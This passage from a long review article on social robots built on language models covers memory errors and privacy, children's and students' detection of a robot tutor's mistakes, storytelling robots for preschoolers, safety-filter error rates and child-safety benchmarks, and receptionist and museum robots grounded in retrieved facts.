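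### How a wrong summary becomes a lasting belief

Suppose a woman tells her robot that she is looking after her daughter's dog, Bruno, until Easter. The model summarizes this as "has a dog called Bruno". In May the robot asks how Bruno is. "Oh, he's gone," she says, and pauses. The robot treats the pause as the end of her turn and offers its condolences, so she doesn't get to add "back to my daughter's". That evening's summary records that her dog has died. The robot's memory now contains two errors about her, and it may well bring up Bruno the next time she seems sad.

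A robot without memory would have lost the first mistake when the conversation ended. Here the mistake remains in the summary, which has replaced the original sentence that could have corrected it. Keeping the original words, as the students' robot did, helps only if the software retrieves them.

Correcting the robot may not be enough either. Pepper's software and the students' robot both added new information to the end of a profile, so the file could contain both "Bruno belongs to her daughter" and "her dog Bruno has died", and the model would have to choose between them. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) points out that people update, correct and withdraw information about themselves all the time, but that earlier tests of long-term memory hardly examine whether a system can keep up. A memory that was accurate when stored can also become outdated, as when a robot keeps asking about a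 husband who has since died.

The file can also include things the robot made up. Pepper's prompt allowed the model to lie so that it would not say "I am an AI", which the researchers class as a hallucination although it is true. The end-of-session summary covers both sides of the conversation, so a holiday the model made up in conversation could come back later as a shared memory.

A robot that remembers people also has to open the right person's profile. The students' robot asked for a username, which speech recognition was especially likely to get wrong. A misheard name could have opened the wrong profile, which might explain why the robot raised subjects a student didn't recognise, though an inaccurate summary would explain it equally well. Datta and colleagues' software identifies people by face, but when someone introduces themselves, it also looks for a similar name in its records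 and merges the two entries if it finds a match. This could combine the records of two different people with similar names, such as Joan and John. Such mix-ups should be rare in a private home, but a café robot with changing visitors would face them constantly.

### What memory improved, and what people asked for

Two experiments compared the same robot with and without memory. In the study with Kim, 43 people, mostly students, filled in a form about preferences such as their favourite comfort food and current hobby. A week later, each watched two videos of the robot answering the same six remarks. In one video it suggested pizza to everybody, and in the other it suggested the comfort food the person had named, such as ramen.

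| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 3.21 | 4.09 |
| Warm | 3.07 | 3.91 |
| Likeable | 3.81 | 4.28 |
| Friendly | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Disturbing (average of four items) | 4.22 | 4.23 |

The robot's ratings for trust and warmth clearly rose, but only to about the middle of the scale. Ratings of its intelligence and lifelikeness hardly changed. Overall, 27 people preferred the version with memory and 16 preferred the one without, a difference that could be due to chance.

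Hasan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *M2HRI*, showed 15 people videos of two small NAO robots running on GPT-4o-mini. When the robots had long-term memory, ratings rose by about 2.5 points out of five for accurate recall and 2.7 for awareness of the user's preferences. These gains mostly confirm that viewers noticed the memory was on. Naturalness, the more interesting measure, rose by only one point. Hasan and colleagues suggest that short-term memory of the current conversation already makes a robot sound fairly natural.

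In both experiments people watched edited or recorded conversations instead of having them. The researchers entered Kim's memories by hand from a form, so that experiment skipped the steps where a model might misunderstand or badly summarise what somebody said. The results show how people react when a robot remembers correctly. Kim's pizza and ramen suggestions are about equally deep, and neither experiment measured whether memory makes talk less repetitive or deeper.

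The other evidence is what people said they liked or wanted. About a third of the young adults in Ghent mentioned that Pepper seemed attentive when it recalled a pet or a trip. In *What Do Older Adults Want?* (2025), 30 older people each had three one-hour sessions with a robot that recalled earlier conversations. They were highly satisfied with being remembered and particularly valued health monitoring and help with recalling their own past. The German students asked for their robot's memory to be improved. Everyone in these studies talked to a robot with memory, so nobody can tell how much they would have enjoyed the same robot without it.

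### The price in privacy

The main concerns in London and Osaka included privacy, the handling of personal data, and the possibility that robots might replace human contact. Satake and colleagues conclude that such robots may offer some older people acceptable, low-intensity support, provided that users can control the robots and the data is properly governed.

The unchanged "disturbing" rating for Kim is weak reassurance, because the participants had typed in only a few harmless preferences a week earlier and knew why the robot had them. An older person at home tells a robot much more, without thinking of it as entering data. One participant in Ghent said that you could confide in Pepper when you felt alone or sad, and anything confided could then enter the profile.

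Pepper's software encrypted that profile, but the model had to read it, so its contents went to OpenAI in the prompt. The Broca team avoided outside companies for this reason and had to accept a weaker model. Robots can also store information about people who never agreed to it. Datta and colleagues' robot creates an entry for each friend or relative a user describes, and stores what the model infers about their jobs, interests and how they are related.

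For a robot that only chats, the measured benefit of memory so far is that the robot seems warmer in a video. That doesn't seem to justify keeping a permanent record of somebody's private life. The case for memory is stronger when a person wants help remembering, as many of those 30 older people did. Even then, the robot could keep just a few dated facts that the person has approved.

Pinto-Bernal and colleagues acknowledge that their participants couldn't see what Pepper had stored, and recommend giving users a way to inspect, change and delete it. This would protect privacy and help users catch mistakes like the one about Bruno. It would work less well for somebody with memory problems, who may not notice that an entry is wrong. A relative could check the file instead, but would read everything the person had told the robot in confidence.

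## Wrong answers in the classroom, and whether students notice

People can usually tell when a companion robot gets facts about their own lives wrong. Pupils are less able to notice a teaching robot's mistakes, because they don't fully know the subject yet.

In *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues tested whether children notice such mistakes. During UK Robotics Week 2023, they brought a Pepper robot to 77 pupils in Years 3 to 5 (roughly 7 to 11 years old) at a primary school in Hatfield, England. Pepper read out mathematics answers from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

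### ChatGPT's own mistakes, replayed

The model made the errors itself, but the researchers chose which ones the children would hear. Before the sessions, they gave the model 29 questions from the Year 3 curriculum and recorded its answers and explanations. It made mistakes on 13 of them. It got both the answer and the explanation wrong on eight questions, gave the right answer with a wrong explanation on four, and gave only some of the possible answers on one.

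Each group then worked through 20 questions in random order. The model had answered only ten of them correctly, so half of Pepper's answers were faulty. That is close to the model's real error rate on these questions (45%), though a current model would do far better.

For each question, the children first wrote down their own answer. Pepper then gave the model's answer, which also appeared on a screen, and the children rated it on a row of five faces. The researchers counted the two faces at one end as "wrong", the two at the other end as "correct" and the middle one as "undecided". If the model's answer was wrong, Pepper apologised and read out a correct answer the researchers had prepared, and the lead researcher went through it with the group.

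| | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 30 | 24 | 23 |
| Wrong answers that pupils rated wrong | 130 of 181 (72%) | 104 of 142 (73%) | 98 of 137 (72%) |
| Correct answers that pupils rated correct | 233 of 300 (78%) | 173 of 240 (72%) | 192 of 241 (80%) |
| Partly correct answers that pupils rated correct | 51 of 119 (43%) | 45 of 98 (46%) | 34 of 80 (43%) |

Children in all three years recognised just under three quarters of the wrong answers. The older pupils did no better, even though everyone got Year 3 questions. Helal and colleagues suggest that the robot's novelty distracted them, or that they were following a different curriculum.

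The paper also reports a significant difference between girls and boys in spotting errors. In the published counts, however, girls and boys recognised wrong answers at almost the same rate (72% and 73%). They differed on correct answers, which boys rated as wrong 22% of the time and girls 10%.

### Comparing Pepper's answer with one's own

The children's written answers help explain how they judged the robot. The next table shows the share of Pepper's answers that they rated wrong.

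| Pepper's answer | Child had solved the question | Child had not solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 176 of 217 (81%) | 156 of 243 (64%) |
| Partly correct | 32 of 177 (18%) | 71 of 120 (59%) |
| Correct | 22 of 533 (4%) | 108 of 248 (44%) |

Children who had solved a question rejected 81% of Pepper's wrong answers and only 4% of its correct ones. Children who hadn't solved it rejected 64% of the wrong answers, but also 44% of the correct ones. Most likely the children compared Pepper's answer with their own and rejected it if the two differed. A child whose own answer was wrong would then reject many of Pepper's correct answers as well as many of its wrong ones.

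The partly correct answers fit this explanation. They apparently came from the five questions where the model's final answer was correct, or correct but incomplete. Children who had solved the question accepted 62% of these answers, probably because the number matched theirs, and so they missed the faulty reasoning. This is worrying for a tutor because its explanations are supposed to be the useful part.

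The model also tended to fail on the questions where the children needed help. They had solved 68% of the questions it answered correctly, but only 47% of those it got wrong.

The setting probably made the children more alert than they would be in an ordinary lesson. They had to judge every answer, and after a few questions they had heard Pepper apologise several times. Up to 20 of them also sat in the same room and could influence each other.

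### A familiar sum and a new rule

Two invented examples show why these results don't carry over to new material.

A girl in Year 3 works out 46 + 27 and writes 73. The robot says 63 because the model didn't carry the ten. Her answer is different, so she does the sum again, carrying the ten, and gets 73 again. She can then rate the robot wrong without having to trust anybody.

Two years later, she has her first lesson on adding fractions with different denominators. The robot explains that she should add the top numbers and then the bottom numbers, so

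$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} = \frac{2}{6}$$

The correct answer is 3/4, but she has no answer of her own to compare with the robot's. She could tell that 2/6 is wrong because it equals 1/3, which is less than the half she started with. But she would have to be comfortable comparing fractions, and she may be too busy learning the rule to check. If she accepts the rule, she will use it on the next question as well. If the robot then makes the same mistake, their answers will match, and she will be reassured that the rule is right.

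The Hertfordshire children always produced an answer before Pepper spoke, and two of the three year groups were revising work from an earlier year. The 72% figure mostly applies to the first situation.

### Errors in material that is new

The closest evidence on the second situation comes from a chatbot that taught introductory statistics to 177 college students and adult learners. Tiffany Li of Stevens Institute of Technology and colleagues planted factual errors in it. The learners could look things up in an online textbook or a search engine, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems, but they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

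The errors also lowered participants' scores on the practice problems. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

The contrast between 15% and 72% exaggerates the effect of new material. The children had to rate every answer, whereas Li's participants chose when to press a button, so some may have had doubts they didn't report. But the explanations Li's participants gave match the fractions example. Some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't help a beginner much. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. Li suggests using such chatbots only after students have first encountered a concept, for instance when they are preparing for a test.

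Wrong feedback doesn't always prevent learning. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 people to four versions of an online mathematics tutor. Three gave LLM-written feedback that was always correct, wrong half the time or always wrong, and the fourth gave none. The people whose feedback was always wrong learned significantly more than those who got none. They were also more confused and spent longer on the problems. Steinbach and colleagues think these learners noticed something was wrong and worked harder as a result.

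That seems plausible, but students can tell when a tutor is always wrong. Feedback that is wrong 50% of the time is closer to what a real robot would give, and the summary of results reports no significant gain for the group that received it. People who knew more mathematics at the start were again better at recognising inaccurate feedback.

### When the robot argues its case

Students may accept a robot's wrong answer if the robot argues for it, even when they have covered the subject in class. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025, *Sense and Sensibility*) had 40 students at a Swedish secondary school, aged about 18 on average, discuss eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with a Furhat robot. The researchers had written the robot's arguments in advance, so no LLM was involved. They made the robot right about six statements and deliberately wrong about two.

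Each student first chose an answer alone. The robot then stated its own answer, gave four arguments for it and asked for a final decision, without revealing who was right. On the two statements where the robot was wrong, 45 of the 80 first answers disagreed with it and were therefore correct. After hearing its arguments, the students changed 34 of these to wrong ones, so the share of correct answers fell from 56% to 14%. In the other 35 cases, the student started with the same wrong answer as the robot and kept it, although the flawed arguments gave them a chance to spot the mistake.

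On the other six statements, the robot's influence raised the share of correct answers from 61% to 95%. Over all eight, the students finished with 75% right, the same score as the robot. They had resisted its influence 11 times when it was wrong and 11 times when it was right.

González-Oliveras and colleagues chose the two statements for the false arguments because students had found them easy in an earlier test. In the experiment, though, students got only 56% right on these statements, which is barely better than guessing and lower than the 66% for the four statements of medium difficulty. They had been taught the theory in class, but many hadn't mastered it. The result therefore shows that a robot can easily shift half-learned ideas, which are common among pupils, but not that it can talk people out of things they firmly know.

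The researchers also varied how certain the robot seemed through its wording, pace and facial expression. When students disagreed with the robot, they came to agree with it 94% of the time if it seemed certain and 71% if it seemed unsure. The researchers recommend that robots express doubt about unreliable information. But the robot varied its certainty only on statements where it was right, so the study doesn't show whether a hesitant manner would have stopped students from accepting the two wrong answers. An LLM robot would also need a way to detect which of its answers are doubtful.

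It is unclear whether experience with AI helps students notice wrong answers. The Swedish students who used LLMs more were more likely to follow the robot when it was wrong. This is weak evidence, because the researchers compared about two dozen characteristics, and one or two would look significant by chance. In Li's experiment, by contrast, the less experienced chatbot users reported fewer errors.

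### Whether a false belief lasts

Neither robot experiment measured lasting false beliefs or lost learning. The Hertfordshire researchers corrected every error on the spot, which was right with children but left no false beliefs to follow up. The Swedish researchers did not test their students again and name a follow-up as future work. Li did find lost learning in practice scores, but with a chatbot and during the learning session. Steinbach and colleagues also leave long-term effects to later research.

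To find out, researchers would have to test the students again some weeks later, on both the topics where the robot made a mistake and those where it didn't. They would have to leave the mistakes uncorrected until then, which a school might reasonably refuse to allow.

It is harder to study whether students notice errors with newer models, because these make fewer mistakes. No More Marking describes a trial of an LLM tutor that made about one error in a thousand messages. At 50 messages a lesson, that is one error every 20 lessons on average. A human supervisor removed the errors before pupils saw them, so the trial couldn't measure the damage they would have done. A pupil who has heard nothing false for weeks has little reason to check, and would probably catch fewer errors than the children in Hatfield, who heard a faulty answer to every other question.

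### What specialists expect

Tisza, Markopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI-powered social robots in education*, asked 16 researchers for their opinions on where these robots are heading, in two rounds between November 2023 and April 2024. This is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously and then rank the ideas from the first round. It did not test any robots or pupils.

The experts ranked teacher's assistant as the most important role, ahead of personal tutor and a robot that answers pupils' questions. They also rated each role from 1 to 6 on how likely it was within five years.

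| Role | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Answering pupils' questions | 4.79 |
| Raising interest in a topic | 4.79 |
| Assisting the teacher in class | 4.29 |
| Personal tutor for self-study | 4.14 |
| Encouraging critical thinking and debate | 3.71 |
| Taking over the teacher's whole job | 1.50 |

The experts therefore thought robots were more likely to supply answers than to get pupils to question them. They disagreed about the quality of those answers. One expected "mainly factually correct responses" to make robots popular as sources of knowledge, while another listed the lack of control over factual correctness as an obstacle.

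Tisza and colleagues call the overall agreement on the ranking of roles substantial, but it was only 0.135 out of 1. The panel agreed fairly strongly (0.598) only that replacing teachers should come last. Its members came from the organisers' professional network and included researchers from mostly wealthy countries. The panel included no teachers or parents, and Tisza and colleagues suggest adding them to future panels.

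## Story and language robots for young children

When a robot tells a four-year-old that gumption means being brave and trying, the child cannot check the definition the way the pupils in Hatfield could check Pepper's answers against their own sums. Developers of robots for this age group therefore tend to limit what the language model can say. They fix the structure of the conversation in advance, usually as a story or a game, and let the model fill in parts of it. This is called scaffolding, a word that teachers also use for help adjusted to a child's level.

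ELLA is a storytelling robot for children aged four to six. A team at Johns Hopkins University built it to teach children words chosen by their parents, and published the results in March 2026. It has an animated face, a moving head and arms, and a plush covering, which the team added after some children found an early version scary.

### Prepared stories and live replies

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote the stories in advance. Each prompt specified a 200-word story on a theme the child liked, such as ponies or Minecraft. The story had to use one target word at least three times and explain it in simple language. A second prompt added three questions. The first was whether the child had liked the story, the second was about something that happened in it, and the third invited the child to use the new word about their own life.

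The researchers then read all 320 stories, four a day for each of ten children over eight days. They removed requests such as one asking a boy to show how he would do a somersault, in case he hurt himself. An automatic filter would probably have passed that request, because the wording is harmless and the danger is that a five-year-old might try it at home.

The team developed the simple format through twelve workshops in families' homes. Early stories were nearly twice as long, introduced three new words at once and paused for questions such as what would happen without gravity. Children struggled to follow them, so the team shortened the stories, limited each one to a single new word and moved the questions to the end.

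The second and third questions each led to two follow-up questions. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote these during the conversation because they had to respond to the child's answers. The model first chose a teaching strategy, such as giving the child fewer answers to pick from. It then wrote one or more short remarks, each with a facial expression and a gesture from a fixed set.

A safety filter checked these live replies before the robot spoke them. ELLA's filter was Llama Guard 4, a model from Meta. If the filter classified a reply as unsafe, the software had GPT-OSS generate a new one. The risk scores proposed for care robots start from the person's request, whereas this filter checks the robot's reply.

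### Eight days in ten homes

On average, the children used ELLA on about six of the eight days and heard about 14 stories, though one child heard only 4 and another 30. Before and after the eight days, the researchers used a picture test to check which of the four target words each child recognised. The average number of words recognised rose by 2.6, to 2.8.

The size of this gain is uncertain. The standard version of such a test shows four pictures for each word, so a child who guesses should get about one of the four words right. The children started at an average of 0.2 words, which suggests that they mostly declined to guess. If they were more willing to guess after a week of answering questions, lucky guesses could account for part of the gain. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a parent reading the same stories aloud would have taught the words just as well.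 The researchers also didn't test the children again later.

Speech recognition caused the most trouble, especially in noisy rooms, because the robot could not tell one speaker from another. The robot sometimes said goodbye and shut down when a child had asked for another story, or implied that a correct answer was wrong. It also interrupted children and answered too late. *ELLA* gives no counts for these errors, but it describes how children understood them. A four-year-old who didn't get his extra story concluded that "she doesn't want to talk to me", whereas older patients in Paris had blamed their hearing or their masks.

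The live replies could also miss the point. After hearing a story about Lottie, a pink axolotl (a kind of salamander), one girl asked the robot to wait and ran off to fetch her own toy axolotl. The robot continued with its questions and told her, "I see you're thinking about Lottie's gumption." The toy would have been a good subject for a longer conversation, but the model worked from text and was meant to complete a vocabulary lesson.

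Another girl was describing a roller coaster when the robot interrupted her with the same definition of "adventure" that it had given one turn earlier. This would be a fault in a companion robot, but vocabulary lessons rely on some repetition, and ELLA's stories used each target word seven times on average. One parent said that children of this age like to hear the same story over and over, but others noticed excitement fading once the words and the story structure had become familiar.

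The researchers found no unsafe content in the conversation logs, and no parent reported feeling uneasy about what the robot said. However, the researchers don't report how often the filter acted, so it may have stopped several bad replies or only rewritten harmless ones.

### A guessing game and a week at school

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (Sundstedt, Wingren and colleagues, 2025) describes TalBot, a Furhat robot in Finland that plays the word-guessing game Alias in Swedish with three children at a time. Thirteen children with language difficulties, aged five and a half to six and a half, helped test and improve it, along with seven educators and student educators.

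In *RoboBuddy in the Classroom*, Tozadore, Ertug and colleagues (2025) used a small humanoid robot for a week with 27 pupils in Switzerland, with an average age of 6.4. The researchers planned the activities with four teachers.

| | ELLA | TalBot | RoboBuddy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 for stories; GPT-OSS 120B for live replies | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5; Phi-3, a small open model that the team trained further |
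| Fixed in advance | Stories, main questions, order of the session | Rules of the game and order of turns | Lesson topic and type of activity |
| Left to the model | Follow-up questions and feedback | Clues, judging guesses, feedback | Stories, explanations, questions and answers |
| Human check | Researchers read the prepared material | Adults in the room, ready to step in | A person approves text before the robot speaks it |
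| What went wrong | Misheard requests, interruptions, late answers | Misheard words | Mispronounced foreign words |

The rules of Alias determine who speaks next, which is one of the hardest things to work out in a group conversation. The model only has to check whether a child has said the right word. It then adds a marker to its reply, and the robot turns its head to the next player.

The game also helps the model recover from misheard words. In one round, the robot described a striped orange and black animal, a child answered "tigel", and the speech recogniser wrote "dig". The model replied that this was almost correct and that the child probably meant "tiger". TalBot's model could infer the intended word from the clue it had given. In the Korean question-answering experiment, a misheard word often ruined the answer because it was part of the question.

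The same leniency could lead the robot to accept a wrong guess, but Sundstedt and colleagues do not report how many guesses it misjudged. In the tiger round, the robot said the correct word itself and passed the turn to the next child. A child practising pronunciation would have benefited from another try, and the developers could make that a fixed step in the game.

When children changed the subject, the model led them back to the game, partly to stop them sharing personal information. This design protects their privacy but also keeps the talk superficial. For example, if a child wants to talk about a sick grandmother, the robot will respond with another clue.

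Sundstedt and colleagues next want TalBot to teach grammar by repeating one grammatical form in its clues. Their sample clue for "trousers" contains four verbs ending in *-s*, beginning with "Daddy Pig wears these to work". They expect a robot to do this more consistently than a person, and plan to test this by counting the forms that robots and educators produce in 15-minute sessions.

RoboBuddy had the strictest supervision of the three. The model wrote a story or explanation on a topic such as how materials bend and stretch, and a person had to approve the text before it went to the robot. Tozadore and colleagues observed no hallucinations. This is encouraging, but they don't say how many texts they checked or how many the reviewers changed, so we can't separate the model's accuracy from the reviewers' corrections.

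Approval also didn't guarantee that the children heard only true things, because reviewers may consider a useful fiction suitable. One day, the children taught the robot words from their own languages, and it mispronounced most of them because its speech synthesiser was set to English. The researchers told the children that the robot was still learning, and the children sympathised, but practice would not have fixed the language setting. The robot's background story was that it came from another planet, and some children drew it sad or alone after its return.

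Tozadore and colleagues could not measure learning, because few children completed the drawing tasks before and after each lesson. In enjoyment ratings, a class that heard the first two lessons as stories gave the week's activities an average of 4.55 out of 5, compared with 3.58 for a class that heard plain explanations. The researchers credit storytelling. But the first class also gave higher ratings to the language activity, which both classes did in the same way, so that class may just have been more enthusiastic.

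### Can preschoolers follow the answers?

A robot's reply can be safe and true but useless to a four-year-old. In *Towards a Child-Appropriate LLM for Child–Robot Conversation* (HRI 2026), Rudenko, Norman and colleagues measured this for free conversation, without a story or game. One of the researchers typed 51 questions that a child might ask a robot, such as "Can you walk?", into software intended for a Pepper robot in a kindergarten. The software used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, instructed to keep answers short and understandable to a six-year-old.

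The models followed the second half of that instruction better than the first. By the age of six, children normally know 89% of the words the models used. But each reply contained an average of 5.5 pieces of information (a simple sentence counts as roughly one), and preschoolers can hold only two or three in memory. Almost a quarter of the sentences were noises such as "beep boop", which the researchers left out of the analysis.

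The models also often failed to give a direct answer. Of the 51 replies, 37 (72.5%) contained none, although most stayed on the subject, and only 7 (13.7%) consisted entirely of a direct answer. Rudenko and colleagues give the example of a child who asks whether the robot can open a door and hears, "I'm still learning how to do that!" An adult understands this as a no, but a preschooler may not. A program labelled the replies by fixed rules, so it may have missed some direct answers with unusual wording.

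Some answers were contradictory. When asked whether it liked being a robot, the model output a statement that it had no feelings, followed by statements that it enjoyed the conversation and that being a robot was fun.

The findings on sentence length are less convincing. The paper states that 54.3% of sentences were longer than preschoolers typically use, but its graph gives 54.3% as the share within a five-year-old's range, so about 46% were longer. The comparison is also with sentences that children say, but children can understand longer ones. ELLA's interruption about the roller coaster contained sentences of 12 and 11 words, above the seven to nine that a six-year-old typically uses, yet the six-year-old listening gave a sensible answer.

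No children took part, and every exchange ended after one reply. Larger models might follow the instruction to be brief more reliably. Still, the results suggest that developers should check the number of pieces of information in a reply as well as its vocabulary. Software could then prompt the model to shorten any reply with more than three.

### What a filter misses and what it blocks

A safety filter can make two kinds of error. It can miss a harmful reply, or it can needlessly block a harmless one. Two rates describe how often each happens:

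$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{harmful replies blocked}}{\text{all harmful replies}}$$

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless replies blocked}}{\text{all harmless replies}}$$

ELLA uses Llama Guard 4 as its filter. In a test by Meta, the filter's developer, it had a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% on English replies, according to NVIDIA's model page.

Suppose a robot's model writes 1,000 replies, of which 10 are harmful. At those rates, the filter would sort them as follows.

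| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmless replies | 109 | 881 | 990 |

The filter reduces the number of harmful replies a child could hear from ten to three. However, only seven of the 116 replies it blocks (6%) are harmful.

In Meta's own test, about 55% of alarms were justified, a figure calculated from the published F1 score of 61% (which combines recall and the share of correct alarms). The share is lower in the example, though the filter is no worse, because only one in a hundred replies is harmful, compared with about one in six in Meta's test. When a robot's model produces fewer harmful replies, the filter has fewer to catch but still blocks some harmless ones by mistake, so a larger share of its alarms are false.

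ELLA's model used its follow-up strategies 682 times during the eight days. If all those replies were harmless and the 11% rate applied, the filter would have triggered about 75 unnecessary rewrites. The real number could be much lower, since the filter is probably less likely to flag talk about ponies than the material in a safety test.

A needless rewrite adds some waiting time with ELLA, but a stock warning does more damage if the child hears that instead. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study in which 14 children at London children's centres played with Gabbo, a soft toy that runs on generative AI. When a five-year-old told it "I love you", the toy answered with a "friendly reminder" to follow the guidelines. The researchers don't identify the cause, but it looks like a safety rule that was triggered at the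 wrong moment. A robot for young children needs a gentler fallback, such as returning to the story.

Low recall is harder to notice because nothing happens when a filter misses something. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) tested three older Llama Guard models on 65 unsafe and 65 safe requests that a student might type. The models caught only 48% to 51% of the unsafe requests. The best model had an accuracy of 72%, which implies that it also flagged about 7% of the safe ones. All three let through a request to find the answers to science questions before an exam.

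Kong's test was partly unfair because more than half of the unsafe requests concerned cheating, which the filters were not built to detect. The documentation page *Llama Guard* lists 14 categories of hazard for version 3, starting with violent crimes. None of these covers a reply that is too frightening or too complicated for a four-year-old, or that teaches the wrong meaning of a word. ELLA's researchers could catch such problems in the stories they read, but the filter would probably have missed them in the live replies.

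### Measuring child safety in text

In May 2026, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) presented a broader test, KIDBench, in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*. They wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, on subjects from bullying and online privacy to self-harm, and put the questions to 13 language models. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for safety, age suitability, emotional support and similar qualities. KIDBench tests text, not robots, and its questions are for children older than ELLA's.

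When nothing in the question suggested that a child was asking, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. The judge found that 88% of answers didn't suit the age group and 80% offered too little protection. Hints of a child, such as a mention of a school friend's drawing, raised scores by 0.89 points on average. Stating the age raised them by 1.67 points over the version with no hints, and every model then scored above 3.8. The best, Qwen-3.6-27B, reached 4.98.

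A robot's developer usually knows who will be talking to it, so stating the age in the prompt is an easy improvement. In simulated five-turn conversations, answers tended to get worse as another model, playing the child, asked more questions. Stating the age raised the scores but did not significantly slow the decline. Answers got worse mainly because they became less warm and standard refusals became more common, rather than because harmful content increased. ELLA's short exchanges give answers less opportunity to decline in this way, which is another argument for scaffolding.

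An ordinary filter would miss some of the worst answers because their advice is good in most conversations. Arif and colleagues examined 65 answers to children who might be suffering harm from a parent or relative. Sixteen (25%) recommended talking to a parent or family member without ruling out the person responsible, which could be dangerous, and only 20 (31%) explicitly suggested an outside or uninvolved adult.

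Arif and colleagues also trained a smaller model, KIDGuardLlama, to score answers in the same way. It gave the same score as DeepSeek 80% of the time and was within one point 96% of the time. Such a filter could check whether a reply suits a child's age, which Llama Guard doesn't do. But these figures only measure agreement with DeepSeek, whose scores the researchers haven't calibrated against those of human experts. A robot for preschoolers would also need a version trained on younger children's questions.

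### Should young children hear live replies at all?

In *Our Coding Adventure*, Ruskov (2025) sees no justification so far for exposing children directly to a language model's output. The paper uses Cubetto, a wooden robot that preschoolers steer by placing coloured blocks on a board. Five small open models wrote game ideas for it, such as a pirate treasure hunt, and the teacher decided what to use.

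The ideas contained many mistakes. The models left necessary parts out of the equipment list and invented command blocks. One suggested guiding a train along a toy railway with Cubetto, which can't drive on the track. Listing the three permitted blocks in the prompt eliminated the invented ones, and a teacher could easily correct the other mistakes. Ruskov also objects when models refuse requests because of concerns about violence or discrimination. Such refusals don't protect children if a teacher reads everything first and can judge whether a story is suitable.

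Other researchers have been similarly cautious. *Yeah, I Can Play That* (2026) describes music sessions with Pepper in a daycare centre in Lübeck, Germany. The team considered using a language model but fully scripted the first sessions. The children answered by pressing "yes" or "no" on the robot's tablet, which avoided the need for speech recognition, the source of most of ELLA's breakdowns.

A robot can still use a model to personalise its talk without generating any of it live. Malnatsky, Wang and colleagues did this in *Dialogic Learning in Child-Robot Interaction* for 100 children aged 9 to 11, who each read a different book and discussed it with a Nao robot once a week for four weeks. A model wrote more than 1,000 lines beforehand to fit into a fixed script. A model with a different prompt scored the lines, and people then checked them, focusing on the low-scoring ones. The scoring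 model rejected, for example, a joke about pirates and "Arrrr-chaic English" as too complex for the age group.

Prepared replies can fail because they have to fit whatever the child says. In the sample dialogue, the robot answers "I know, right?" when a child says they loved the part where Peter Pan flies to Neverland. The same reply would make no sense to a child who hadn't read that far.

The main argument for live dialogue is that ELLA can respond when a child mentions something no script would have covered, such as a trip to Disney World. The children were also using almost one more word per turn by the second half of the study. But the study doesn't show that the live replies caused the longer turns or the vocabulary gain. The prepared stories might have taught the words on their own, and parents had coached some of the children to speak in full sentences. Researchers could test this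 by giving two groups the same robot and the same stories, with live follow-up questions for one group and prepared ones for the other.

Until someone does that, Ruskov has a point about the lack of justification, although ELLA's logs show no sign of harm. Letting a robot generate a few sentences live after a story that an adult has read seems a reasonable risk if someone is listening, but unrestricted conversation with a preschooler is much harder to defend.

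Having someone listen can be difficult. RoboBuddy's system requires a person to approve each text, which few families will want to do at bedtime. The University of Cambridge researchers advise parents to join in the play and to keep AI toys in shared rooms, where they can hear the conversation. But shared rooms are noisy, and some families moved ELLA from the living room to a bedroom so that it could hear the child better.

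## Receptionist and museum-guide robots tied to a set of facts

Visitors ask a robot receptionist whatever they like, so its developers can't read every answer in advance, as ELLA's developers could read every story before a child heard it. They usually leave the conversation open, but give the language model information about the place and instruct it to answer from that.

*FurChat* (Cherakara, Varghese and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, a robot receptionist for the National Robotarium, a robotics research centre in Edinburgh. It combined Furhat, the talking head from the Stockholm study, with text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model used for that study's Swedish conversations.

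The team copied text from the centre's website by hand and sorted it by the types of question visitors might ask. When a visitor spoke, a classifier matched the sentence to one of these types. The software then added the corresponding text to the prompt, along with the robot's personality and the last few turns of the conversation. For anything else, the model relied on its training. In the published sample dialogue, the robot describes the centre and one of its healthcare projects (SPRING, which also produced the Paris hospital robot), then tells a joke and recommends the film *I, Robot*.

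That dialogue is the only evidence in the paper. Cherakara and colleagues report no test with visitors and no count of true and false answers. They expected the database to reduce hallucinations but not eliminate them. Freethink's *First-of-its-kind robot receptionist is like ChatGPT with a face* repeats the researchers' statement that the robot gave visitors accurate information, but nobody had measured its accuracy.

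The classifier is a weak point. If it didn't recognise a question about the Robotarium, the model would receive no stored text and would answer from its training, sounding just as confident.

### One question through a retrieval system

FurChat's method requires someone to anticipate the kinds of question visitors will ask. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) avoids this by searching the documents for passages close in meaning to the visitor's question. Kucia, Grabek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Make Museums More Interactive?*, explain each step of a system that answered spoken questions at a Warsaw art exhibition for a month. The system used a ceiling microphone and four loudspeakers instead of a robot, but a robot could use the same software.

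Suppose a visitor asks such a system in a science museum, "What time is the next planetarium show?"

1. **Cutting up the documents.** Before the museum opens, the software divides its documents into passages. In Warsaw, 226 documents became 11,596 passages of up to 5,000 characters. Neighbouring passages overlapped by 200 characters, so that a cut was less likely to separate a rule from its exception.
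2. **Turning text into numbers.** The software computes an embedding for each passage, the same kind of list of numbers that companion robots use to search their memories.
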